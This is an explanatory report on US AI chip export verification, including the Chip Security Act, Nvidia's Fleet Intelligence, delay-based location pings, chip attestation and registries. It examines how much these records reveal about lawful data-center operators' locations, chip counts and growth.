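# What AI chip location checks, device identities and registries reveal about lawful operators

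## What operators must prove about their chips, and who receives the proof

AI chip verification means checking, after a sale, which individual processors a buyer holds and where they are. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI processors to China and some other countries, but smugglers get around the restrictions. Congress, the Commerce Department and the chip maker Nvidia are therefore moving toward asking owners abroad for regular proof of where their chips are. Smugglers will try to avoid giving it. Owners who comply show that their chips are where they should be, but they may also reveal where their data centers are, how many chips they run, how fast they are growing, whom they serve and when their machines are busy.

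### Why regulators look for chips after the sale

An AI chip is a high-end processor for training or running AI models. Those discussed here are mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations in parallel. They run by the thousand in data centers, which are buildings that supply servers with electricity, cooling and network connections. The operator is the company or public body that runs the chips. Some operators run chips for their own use, while cloud providers rent computing capacity to customers, called tenants, over the network. A neocloud is a cloud provider that specializes in renting out AI chips.

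An export control allows certain goods to leave a country, or move from one foreign country to another, only on the government's terms, often with a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the US controls on AI chips, which began in 2022. These controls still apply after a chip reaches its buyer. They cover GPU hardware "in perpetuity", as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2025), so even a foreign data center that only houses its tenants' servers may face liability for restricted GPUs inside them.

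Sellers may not know where their chips end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the chips are sold. Some customers buy from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others from small resellers around the world, which get their stock through a few large distributors. Nvidia and the server builders are not answerable for what happens after a resale unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with about as much computing power as one or two leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate is uncertain because smugglers hide the trade, but even a much lower figure would explain the interest in tracking.

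Inspectors can visit a data center and read the serial numbers, but a determined smuggler can prepare for the visit. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe an alleged scheme in which the conspirators replaced servers they had already shipped with non-working replicas that had manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. Proof produced by the chip itself is attractive because a secret key inside a chip is much harder to copy than a sticker.

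A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, and a Chinese company can rent chips in a third country without importing any. BIS addressed this with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or certain other countries. The rule also adds license requirements, with exceptions, for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. BIS therefore has a reason to ask who uses the chips as well as where they are.

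### Four kinds of record

In a location ping, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message and measures how long the chip's signed reply takes to arrive. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server.

A device identity is a lasting identifier for one chip, such as its certified key or serial number. The chip proves its identity remotely by signing a statement, called an attestation, with a secret key built into it. Software on the operator's server sends the attestation to a verifier, such as the chip maker. The verifier learns which chip signed it and, with some kinds of attestation, what firmware the chip runs.

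A chip registry is a database that links device identities to owners, authorized locations and sometimes end users. Sellers and operators supply the entries, and a government agency, or a body working for it, maintains them.

Software on the operator's machines regularly sends a monitoring service telemetry, which includes measurements such as power draw, temperature and utilization. Checking that a chip has not gone to China does not require these measurements, but the same software can do both tasks. Nvidia (2026), for example, describes the program that its monitoring service installs on each server as an agent for "GPU telemetry collection and attestation".

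Pings, identities and registries depend on one another. A ping reply has to carry a device identity, because a reply that any machine could send would prove nothing about a particular chip. A verified identity and location are of little use to an enforcement officer without a list of the chips that belong there. Avellar and Grunewald make the same point about site visits, which work best when inspectors arrive with reliable export records. An operator asked to prove location will therefore usually have to answer pings, identify its chips and register them.

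### The Chip Security Act

The main proposed US law is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In June a member of the House offered a version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a security mechanism on every covered chip sent to a foreign country or transferred within one. The mechanism must be one that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". Covered chips are those designed or marketed for data centers. The requirement would not apply to chips in the United States.

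In early December 2026, the Act was close to becoming law. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, by Bloomberg's Eastland, cites unnamed sources who said that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott had agreed on December 3 to its inclusion in the final defense package, after House and Senate leaders had done the same. Congressional leaders had not yet released the text, and Congress still had to pass the package, which it has done every year for half a century. The same sources said the bill had changed little in the negotiations, so the June text is a reasonable but uncertain guide to the final one.

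What an operator would actually have to hand over is still open. Huizenga's text lists several acceptable mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, or another entity that the Secretary finds reliable, that it can account for all the chips
- pings from a trusted landmark server, through secure software or firmware
- any other method that gives the Secretary "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

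(In this list, an attestation is a company's declaration about its stock, not a statement signed by a chip, as it is elsewhere in this subject.) The Secretary may set different mechanisms for different regions and parties. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects on enforcement grounds that on-site inspections are only one option among several, and that "periodic" visits could leave time to move incriminating equipment. The choice of mechanism also affects how much a lawful operator discloses. A yearly visit shows one inspector what is in the racks that day, while a ping system could add a daily entry for every chip to a file that someone else keeps.

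The June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence or physical changes to hardware. It provides for a possible government record of chips and end users, and directs the Secretary to prioritize confidentiality in later enhancements. Commerce's final rule may require someone to inform BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still held by a permitted user. A system built on that provision alone could give BIS only a list of failures, with few entries for a careful operator.

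### Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds

Industry resisted the bill at first. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

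On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data-center GPUs. According to the release, customers use the service to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and it covers over 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites after shipment. Nvidia had described the service as optional when introducing it in December 2025, and had said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

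Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or how it would verify location during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The requirement is Nvidia's own policy, so it applies only to operators that use Nvidia's chips. Still, it could take effect well before any rule under the Chip Security Act, which would have up to a year to appear.

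### Who receives the records

Of the recipients, the chip maker has the most direct access today. Under Fleet Intelligence, the agent on each GPU server sends its data to a portal on NGC, Nvidia's cloud platform, according to a technical post Nvidia published in May 2026. The November release describes customers verifying their own products, and customers do use the dashboard, but Nvidia holds the data behind it.

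Nvidia may also run the landmark servers. Before the service came out, an Nvidia official said the service would estimate a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's own servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The June text of the Act does not reserve that role for the manufacturer. Another company or a public agency could run the landmark servers, and it would then learn the identity, network address and reply time of each chip that responded.

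BIS receives whatever its audits call for, which could be a yes or no for each site or the underlying records. It is unclear from Nvidia's announcement which it will be. BIS is short of money and staff for the task, and Avellar and Grunewald think the $450 million the administration requested for the agency for fiscal year 2027 would not close the gap. They conclude that the workable methods are those in which private parties do much of the checking. One option is to use private auditors accredited by BIS, though no accreditation system exists yet. Under their scheme, an operator would give the auditor an inventory with serial numbers, a facility layout or rack map, and the shipping and receiving logs before a site visit. A reader could learn more about the inside of a data center from these records than from any number of location pings.

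Encryption hides the contents of the traffic from network carriers, but they can still see which address exchanges messages with a landmark server or monitoring service, when, and in what volume.

The remaining recipients are unintended. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service may steal the records, and a court, a legislative committee or another agency may obtain them lawfully. Each additional party that keeps a copy gives these recipients another source.

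### An example operator

The effect of all this depends on what an operator has to hide. Suppose, for example, that a neocloud based outside the United States runs 24,000 H100-class chips at three sites. The H100 is a data-center GPU from Nvidia's Hopper generation.

| Site | Chips | Who uses them |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16,000 | One AI lab, which rents the whole site |
| B | 6,000 | Many tenants, who share it |
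| C | 2,000 | A defense ministry, for which the operator reserves the site |

Nvidia's new requirement would apply to this company, which has a little under a quarter as many GPUs as Fleet Intelligence now covers. The Chip Security Act would also apply, at least to chips the company imports after Commerce's rule takes effect. The agent works on the company's Hopper chips, but the service offers cryptographic attestation only for the two later generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid. If so, the company would send Nvidia its telemetry but could not use the service to supply the signed proof of identity that an audit is supposed to rely on.

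A record can reveal information about such an operator by stating it, which is direct disclosure. If a registry entry lists site C as the location of 2,000 chips and the ministry as their end user, anyone who reads the entry learns both facts.

Telemetry doesn't directly record whether the lab at site A has begun to train a new model. But if the power draw of nearly all 16,000 chips rises within a few minutes and stays high for weeks, a rival who sees the figures may well infer that it has. That inference could be wrong, because heavy demand from the lab's own customers might conceivably produce a similar pattern.

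Linkability is the ability to tell that two messages came from the same chip or the same operator, even without a name. Suppose a landmark server's log identifies chips only by their keys. If the same 500 keys appear at site B in March and at site C in June, a reader can tell that somebody moved 500 chips between the two sites. The reader may not know who owns the chips, but a leaked registry entry for one of them would reveal its owner, and probably the owner of the other 499.

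## How precisely a location ping can place a data center

A landmark server measures only a delay, which someone has to convert into a distance to work out which places lie within it. One ping can usually narrow the location of a lawful operator's data center only to a large region, but that region may have only one building that could hold the chips.

### From a delay to a distance

Take site A, where the example operator runs 16,000 chips for an AI lab. A ping to one of them has four steps:

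1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, which is a newly generated random number, and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. Since the number is new, nobody can have stored a suitable reply on a computer closer to the landmark.
3. The landmark notes when the reply arrives and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
4. The landmark subtracts the time the chip needed to prepare the reply, and converts the rest into a distance limit.

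The server's main processor relays messages between the GPU and the network, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned outline of how to build a location-checking system. The design has to stop that processor from copying the GPU's key, or a computer in a permitted country could answer for a chip somewhere else.

The conversion in the last step uses one formula:

distance ≤ (round-trip time − processing time) × signal speed ÷ 2

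The division by two accounts for the signal traveling out and back. Light in glass fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each millisecond of net delay (the round trip minus processing time) allows for 100 km of distance.

If a landmark in another city measures a net delay of 2.5 ms to site A, the chip can be at most 250 km away. That places it within a circle of about 196,000 square km, roughly the size of Senegal. A landmark in the same metropolitan area might measure 0.3 ms, which limits the distance to 30 km and the area to about 2,800 square km, a little more than Luxembourg. The area shrinks with the square of the delay, so a nearby landmark can narrow the location much more than a distant one.

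Processing time is a weak point in the calculation because the landmark can't measure it. If the landmark subtracts more time than the chip took, the distance limit will be too small and may exclude the chip's true position. The safe choice is to subtract the shortest time that any chip of that model could need. Any extra time the chip takes then counts as distance. At site A, an extra half millisecond would raise the limit from 30 to 80 km and the area from 2,800 to about 20,000 square km. Network congestion causes a similar error. A forum post, *AI Compute Governance*, attributes inaccurate estimates to formulas that treat congestion as a constant, and proposes measuring the delay in two parts instead.

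The true distance is usually well below the limit set by the ping time, because cables follow roads and coastlines and routers briefly hold data before passing it on. An operator can add further delay, which makes a chip look farther away, but can't make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows.

A smuggler has a few ways to make a chip seem closer than it is. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a chip behind a private microwave link could in principle be 45 km away and still reply within 0.3 ms. Brass and Aarne (2024) warn of a more practical method in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the IAPS report that the unsigned outline builds on. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank where Grunewald also works.) Their example is dark fiber, cable outside the busy public network. Signals on it avoid most of the usual congestion and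 routing delays, so a distant chip can reply as fast as a nearer one on an ordinary connection.

An official looking for smugglers has to allow for cheating and accept a wider area. Someone who only wants to find a lawful operator's building can assume an ordinary connection and estimate a shorter, more realistic distance from the same delay. The official's extra margin therefore gives a lawful operator little privacy.

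### Several landmarks and repeated pings

A second landmark adds a second circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap. Suppose two landmarks are 50 km apart on either side of site A, and each places the chip within 30 km. The overlap covers about 225 square km, less than a twelfth of either circle. Landmarks in the same direction from the site help much less, because their circles cover mostly the same ground.

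In the unsigned outline, the chip first connects to one landmark, which passes the chip's network address to others within range of the place where the chip is supposed to be. Each of these measures the delay to the chip several times, typically 20, and keeps the shortest result. The landmarks also ping one another across known distances and use the results to draw a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay, with about 95% of the observed distances below it. This curve gives a tighter limit than the speed of light in fiber, but it is occasionally wrong.

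Keeping the shortest delay makes sense because congestion can only add time. At 20 measurements a day, a single chip at site A would produce 7,300 in a year, and the one least delayed by traffic would set the limit. The other 15,999 chips would add more measurements, if a reader of the log can tell that they are in the same building. A year's log would probably place site A more precisely than any one day's pings.

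Repeating pings can only improve precision so far, because it doesn't remove delays that are always present, such as those from a cable that takes a long detour. Some internet providers in regions with less developed networks send domestic traffic through other countries and back, which can make a chip look much farther away than it is. The outline recommends placing landmarks where they connect directly to the providers that chip owners use. That would make enforcement more reliable, and it would also reveal the locations of lawful sites more precisely.

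Cost is unlikely to keep landmarks sparse. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a landmark network, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware. Even $12.5 million a year is small next to a chip maker's profits.

### Published accuracy figures

IAPS puts the accuracy of delay-based methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other factors. GPS is usually accurate to about 3 to 100 meters, but someone can fake its signals for as little as $200. IAPS prefers delay-based methods because they are harder to fake, and considers them precise enough for enforcing export controls.

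Supporters of the Chip Security Act cite figures within that range. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km), which it describes as precise enough for near-perfect accuracy at country level. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, puts the location within about 50 miles (80 km).

The unsigned outline describes two experiments. In a 2022 paper, Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz reported a median error below 100 km in Europe, using 80 landmarks drawn from a network of 3,500 nodes. Peiyao Sheng and colleagues reached similar precision in the United States in 2024, with 450 landmarks. A hundred kilometers is 62 miles, close to the foundation's figure. These methods come from research on locating internet computers in general, and according to the outline, their accuracy in the permitted countries still needs to be tested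 empirically. The foundation says a small team of data center security experts has demonstrated ping-based location on the H100, so the method at least runs on the example operator's chips.

The most precise of the recent figures, about 20 miles (32 km) at best, comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took it from Tech Times. The Voltgrid story doesn't explain how CSET arrived at the number or how many landmarks that accuracy would take, so it is hard to compare with the others. CSET's figure may describe favorable conditions, while 60 miles describes typical ones.

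Nvidia has been vaguer about precision. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, an Nvidia official said the company's software would give a sense of a chip's location "on par with what other internet-based services can provide". Services that guess a visitor's location from a network address often find the right city but can be badly wrong.

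None of these numbers guarantees privacy. A median error of 60 miles means that half of the estimates are closer than that, and some may be within a mile or two. The operator can't control which half its estimate falls into, and a reader of the log can't tell, so the reader must search the whole area. A circle with a radius of 60 miles covers about 29,000 square km, while one with a radius of 20 miles covers about 3,300.

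### From a region to a building

A large cluster must be in a building with enough power, which rules out most of the places in such a circle. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the 2,000 servers at site A need roughly 20 megawatts before cooling. Few buildings have that much power. Satellite images and building permits help list those that do, and operators announce many of them. The useful measure of a ping's precision is therefore how many buildings on that list are inside the circle.

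Suppose first that site A is in a dense data-center region, and that 50 buildings within the 30 km limit could house it. Someone who had only the ping would have a one in 50 chance of picking the right one. If the buildings were evenly spaced, the overlap between the two landmarks' circles would contain about four of them. But data centers often stand side by side to share power lines and network connections, so all 50 could be in the same few business parks, and more landmarks would not separate them. Voltgrid News also concludes from CSET's figure that pings can't reliably tell nearby data centers apart.

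Now suppose that site A stands beside a hydroelectric dam, far from any other building with that much power. A ping from the nearest landmark, in a distant city, places the site within 250 km. This circle is about 70 times as large as before and includes the city, which has other data centers. Over an ordinary connection, though, those data centers would normally reply in much less than 2.5 ms. A reader who sees 2.5 ms month after month, and trusts the operator not to delay its replies, can therefore rule out the city. That leaves only the building beside the dam, so the reader can identify the site even though the ping is less precise.

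Real networks would probably tend toward this pattern. Avellar and Grunewald would put landmarks in or near major data-center hubs, and densely near jurisdictions with a high risk of diversion. Operators with many neighbors would then get the smallest circles, while a remote operator would get a large circle that gives it little protection.

Site C would be harder to find this way. Its 2,000 chips need only about 2.5 megawatts before cooling, which an ordinary commercial data center could supply. But a reader who knows the chips serve a defense ministry can shorten the list again by starting with the buildings the ministry owns or guards.

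In many cases the building is already known, and the ping connects it to particular chips. If a reader knows that a large data center stands beside the dam but not whose machines are in it, a reply signed by one of the example operator's chips may answer that question.

The network address a reply comes from reveals more than the delay does, because public records often show which organization holds a block of addresses. The security firm Lava did something similar with monitoring software that operators had left open to the internet. It found more than 12,000 GPUs on just over 2,000 public addresses and tied them to nearly 300 organizations, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. Lava cautioned that locating a machine by its address "is not definitive", because traffic may pass through a proxy or other relay in another country. An address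 can also belong to a company's central gateway and reveal little about the site behind it.

A verifier may deliberately investigate the address. The unsigned outline suggests that, to avoid accusing an honest operator, the verifier check suspicious results against the traffic's route, the names of the machines along it, and databases of network addresses. It also suggests asking internet providers and chip users how their networks fit together. Router names often include a code for a city or building. In the dense region, such a code could identify one of the 50 buildings even though the delay could not.

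### The claim that a ping shows only a region

Supporters of location checks argue that a ping doesn't show exactly where a chip is. The Center for AI Safety says the method gives an approximate location, needs no change to the hardware and creates no backdoor. In its report, IAPS rules out "any kind of invasive, unilateral monitoring" and describes a mechanism that lets owners make verifiable claims about roughly where their chips are.

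The claim is correct for one delay measured from one distant landmark. In practice, it holds only if the area contains many buildings that could house the chips, and the reader has no network address that narrows the choice and no other record of the site. The last condition is hard to meet because Avellar and Grunewald recommend a chip registry to make spoofing harder. Anyone with access to both the registry and the ping record can look up the address, and the ping only confirms it. A cost-benefit analysis summarized on CSET's *Export Controls* page concludes that the most effective system would likely supplement pings with a small number of physical inspections, for which inspectors would need the address.

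The precision a check needs also depends on its purpose. IAPS separates the narrow problem of showing that a chip is not in a restricted country from the general problem of finding a chip anywhere. The narrow problem often needs very little precision. If site A is 1,500 km from the nearest restricted border, it is enough to show that the chip is within 250 km of a landmark in the same area, and using a closer landmark would only reveal more about a lawful operator.

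However, IAPS says the general version could be used to find large clusters of active chips in a region, which might indicate that someone is training an AI model, and to roughly estimate the model's size. IAPS also lists detecting a change in a chip's usual delay, which could mean that someone has moved the chip. Regulators might have good reasons to want this information, but it goes well beyond confirming that a chip is in a permitted country.

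Data centers near a restricted border need a more precise location check. If site A were 40 km from one, it would need a nearby landmark and a net delay below 0.4 ms to show that it was on the right side. The unsigned outline calls for particularly dense coverage around Taiwan and South Korea. It also suggests authenticated satellite positioning for data centers near a border, whose owners would have to install antennas. A satellite fix can be accurate to a few meters, so an operator that supplied one could no longer claim to reveal only a region.

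An operator might try to hide its exact location by delaying its replies, but the verifier may treat a slow reply as suspicious. The outline proposes a maximum delay beyond which the system would repeat the check. Any deliberate blurring of the location would therefore have to be part of the agreed design.

Avellar and Grunewald grade verification methods by how much access they require to an operator's premises, internal systems, or proprietary and sensitive information. They rate delay-based verification "Not Invasive", the mildest of three grades. A ping fits this grade because nobody has to enter the building or open a customer's file. They rate audits of how much computing a cloud provider supplies to each customer "Relatively Invasive", and on-site inspections "Invasive".

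The mildest grade fits location pings imperfectly, though. In the appendix, a method earns that grade if it relies on information that is public or that the operator already reports, and a chip's reply time is neither. The operator also has to let the landmark's traffic through its firewall, which is a small form of access to its systems. More importantly for a lawful operator, the grade covers what a verifier must ask for to collect the replies, not what someone could infer from them afterwards. A method can therefore deserve the grade and still let someone identify the building beside the dam.

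## What device identities reveal about cluster size and growth

Every ping reply carries the identity of the chip that sent it. Anyone who keeps the replies can therefore count an operator's chips and track them from month to month, even without knowing which building they are in.

### How a chip proves which chip it is

Nvidia designed its attestation procedure for confidential computing, a group of features that protect a tenant's data from the company running the machine. Before sending anything secret, the tenant can confirm that it has reached a genuine Nvidia GPU with approved firmware. A location check can use the same procedure. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a security study of these features, describes it roughly as follows:

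1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a secret signing key into the chip. Nvidia states that the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host server.
2. The chip holds a certificate for this key, which belongs to a chain of five. The chip supplies two of them and the driver software supplies the other three, ending in Nvidia's own root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, so a tampered driver can't substitute a false one.
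3. The verifier checks the signatures in the chain and asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
4. The verifier sends the chip a new random number. The chip returns a report containing that number and a set of measurements, which are short digests of its firmware and settings. It signs the report with a second key, derived from its fused secret and its current firmware.
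5. The verifier checks the signature and the number, and compares the measurements with reference values from Nvidia.

The random number makes every report different, but the certificate for the fused key stays the same. The second key should change when the operator updates the firmware, but the fused key signs the new key's certificate, so a reader can still link reports from before and after the update.

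*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says the procedure works on both Hopper and Blackwell chips. The example operator's H100s can therefore attest, though not through Fleet Intelligence.

### Who learns of a check

The verifier may be a tenant, the operator, a regulator or a company working for one of them. In most of these arrangements, Nvidia also learns which chip is involved.

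In the setup Nvidia's documentation labels *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*, software on the server collects the evidence and Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service checks it. According to the service's privacy notice, Nvidia collects IP addresses, the chip's unique identity and the certificates that identify it. Nvidia promises to delete the data once it no longer needs them for providing the service, security, debugging or troubleshooting, but sets no deadline.

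Nvidia also announced that it would require API keys from August 15, 2025, and slow down requests without a key. Customers need an Nvidia account to get a key, so Nvidia can normally connect a check to an account as well as to a chip. If a tenant at site B runs the check under its own account, Nvidia gets evidence of which chips that tenant is renting.

Along with a pass or fail, whoever requests a check can receive information that includes an identifier for the chip, its hardware model, and its driver and firmware versions. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in the result.

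If an operator uses another company's verifier, that company receives the GPU's evidence, and Nvidia still receives it too. Intel, for example, offers a service that checks the processor's evidence itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia.

An operator can instead check the report on its own server. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* explains that the software still uses Nvidia's servers for reference values and revocation checks. An example in Nvidia's *API Documentation* shows that a revocation query contains the certificate's serial number. When the certificate belongs to a single chip, Nvidia can tell from the query that someone is checking that chip, although it never receives the report.

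Of Nvidia's own products, Trust Outpost probably reveals the least to Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, it keeps reference and revocation data on the customer's premises, for sites with strict data-sovereignty rules or no outside connection. Individual checks therefore don't have to reach Nvidia. But the customer needs an agreement with Nvidia to use it, and an outside verifier that insists on seeing the reports would still see the device identities in them.

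### Counting chips and following them

If every chip at site A answers a daily check, one day's log contains 16,000 different certificates, and anyone who reads it can count them. The reader can then use the hardware model to convert the count into computing power, because Nvidia publishes each model's speed.

Fleet Intelligence makes the count even easier. Nvidia runs its integrity checks daily or on demand, and lets customers view their inventory by "compute zone", a group of machines enrolled in the same physical or cloud location, so Nvidia doesn't have to work out which chips belong together. An optional field in the attestation result also identifies a GPU's connections to the switches inside its server. Chips connected to the same switches are probably in the same server, so this field could show how the operator has arranged its machines.

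A series of logs shows growth. Suppose the example operator's site B was smaller in the spring, and every installed chip answered at least one check each month:

| Month | Chips that answered | Seen for the first time | Missing since the previous month |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5,000 | – | – |
| April | 5,600 | 640 | 40 |
| May | 5,580 | 0 | 20 |
| June | 6,000 | 920 | 500 |

The totals alone show that site B grew by 420 chips in June. The identities show that the operator installed 920 chips and removed 500. If those 500 appear at site C in the same month, the reader learns that the defense ministry's site has grown from 1,500 chips to 2,000. A rival would learn how fast the operator is adding new chips, even when it moves old ones elsewhere and the totals understate the growth.

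The smaller losses in April and May are harder to interpret. A chip stops responding whether it has failed, gone into storage or passed to a buyer outside the system. If its key reappears at the same site three weeks later, the chip was probably repaired. If the chip appears under another company's account, the operator has probably sold it. Chips that disappear in groups of eight suggest that someone removed whole servers.

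The verifier has a reason to keep this history for enforcement. The IAPS report *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that regulators look for chips that used to report their location and have stopped. A verifier can find those chips only if it has a record of which chips answered before. IAPS compares remote attestation to the system for mobile phones, in which each phone sends the network a unique number and the network rejects phones reported stolen. Honest customers' phones send their numbers too, so the network can recognize them every time.

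### Estimating the total from a sample

Checking only some of an operator's chips usually doesn't hide the total from the verifier that picks the sample, since the verifier needs a list to pick from. But other parties may see the checks without the list. For example, Nvidia might answer revocation queries for a separate verifier, or a thief might obtain part of a log.

Suppose that a verifier picks 400 chips at random at site A and checks them, then does the same a week later, and that 10 chips are in both rounds. Those 10 are 2.5% of the second round, so the first 400 chips are probably about 2.5% of the whole site. The estimate is:

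total ≈ chips in round 1 × chips in round 2 ÷ chips in both

That gives 400 × 400 ÷ 10 = 16,000. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many marked ones they catch next time. A chip's lasting identity acts as the mark.

Two rounds give only a rough estimate, because the number of repeats depends on chance. When the average is 10, the actual number is typically about three higher or lower. Seven repeats would give an estimate of about 22,900 chips, and 13 would give about 12,300. The typical error is roughly 30%, and some estimates will be worse.

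The error shrinks quickly as rounds accumulate, because the reader can compare every round with every other. It is roughly one divided by the square root of the total number of repeats:

| Rounds of 400 | Pairs of rounds to compare | Expected repeats | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 32% |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 10 | 45 | 450 | 5% |
| 30 | 435 | 4,350 | 1.5% |

After 30 daily rounds, a little over half of site A's chips would have answered at least once, and the reader would already know the total to within a few hundred. After a year, all but one or two chips would probably have answered, and the reader could count them.

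These figures assume that the site keeps the same chips and that every chip is equally likely to be checked in each round. Anyone reading the log must also know which site the checks come from. If the log mixes random checks from sites A and B, the estimate will be their combined total of 22,000 chips.

The method can still work if the cluster grows between rounds. If the operator adds 4,000 chips between two rounds and removes none, the expected number of repeats falls from 10 to eight, and the formula gives the new total of 20,000. But two rounds couldn't reliably detect that growth, because the estimate's normal error is larger than 4,000 chips. A reader would need many rounds before and after the expansion.

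Sampling that isn't random can give a misleading picture of a site's size. A verifier that checks some chips more often than others will see extra repeats, which make the site look smaller. A verifier that checks every chip once before repeating any will see no repeats at first. But if it checks 400 chips per round and the first repeat comes after 40 rounds, the site has 16,000 chips.

The operator could hide the total by offering the same 400 chips every time. All 400 would repeat, so the formula would give a total of 400. But the verifier would learn nothing about the other 15,600 chips, any of which could be in another country. To detect diversion, sampling has to cover the whole site eventually, and if the identities last, anyone who sees enough checks can estimate the site's size.

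A rival may be able to estimate the number of chips at a site without a log. In confidential computing, the verifier often runs on the tenant's own virtual machine, so a tenant can learn the identities of the chips it rents. A rival could rent 400 chips at site B twice and estimate the total from how many appear both times. But cloud providers don't usually assign machines at random, and a returning customer may get many of the same ones, so the estimate would probably be too low.

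### Numbers issued in order

Consecutive serial numbers can reveal a total from just a few examples. During the Second World War, Allied analysts studied the serial numbers on captured and destroyed German tanks, whose makers had numbered many parts in sequence. From these numbers they estimated that Germany had built 246 tanks a month between June 1940 and September 1942, while conventional intelligence put the figure at about 1,400. German records later showed 245. Statisticians call this the German tank problem, and the usual formula is:

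total ≈ m + m ÷ k − 1

Here *m* is the highest number the analyst has seen and *k* is how many they have seen. The formula adds the average gap between those numbers to *m*, because the series probably ends about one gap later.

Suppose the example operator numbers its servers at site A from 1 upward, and a leaked maintenance record lists servers 212, 655, 1,030, 1,388 and 1,670. The formula gives 1,670 + 334 − 1 = 2,003 servers, or about 16,000 chips at eight per server. With only five numbers, the estimate is very uncertain, and a 95% range would run from 1,670 servers to about 3,040. A second leak six months later could show how far the numbering had advanced, and so how many servers the operator had added.

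The formula works only if the numbers are consecutive, the starting point is known, and every number in use is equally likely to leak. It estimates the size of whatever series the numbers belong to. If Nvidia's serial numbers were consecutive, they would help someone estimate Nvidia's production, while an operator's own server names would help them estimate the size of that operator's fleet. A registry that numbered its entries in order could reveal how many chips it covered.

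Random identifiers defeat this method if the issuer draws them from a range far larger than the number of chips, and if nothing in them follows the order of issue. The highest number seen then depends on the size of the range and is no use for estimating how many chips exist. The example query in Nvidia's *API Documentation* has a serial number of 16 hexadecimal digits, which allows about 18 quintillion values. That range would be large enough, though one example can't establish how Nvidia assigns the numbers. Random numbering also makes recalls harder, because the issuer can no longer recall a faulty batch by announcing a range and has to look up each chip.

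Random identifiers do not prevent counting or repeat sampling, because a random number that never changes still identifies a chip. They also give little protection if they appear alongside a consecutive number, such as a server name or a printed serial number in an auditor's inventory.

### Recognizing a chip by its behavior

Nertney and Mandakolathur list sophisticated physical attacks among the threats that Nvidia's confidential computing does not cover. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) warn that someone with physical access might extract a chip's key using a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. A decoy at the approved site could then answer in the chip's place. They propose recognizing each GPU by a fingerprint made up of small manufacturing differences.

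The program makes a GPU's processing units (streaming multiprocessors) race to read and increase a shared counter. Over many rounds, it records the order in which the units reach the counter, which varies from one GPU to another. A number called a seed sets how long each unit waits before starting, so the same GPU gives a different pattern for each seed. Before a sale, someone would record the chip's patterns for many seeds. A verifier could later send one of those seeds, compare the chip's answer with the record, and time the reply as it would an ordinary ping.

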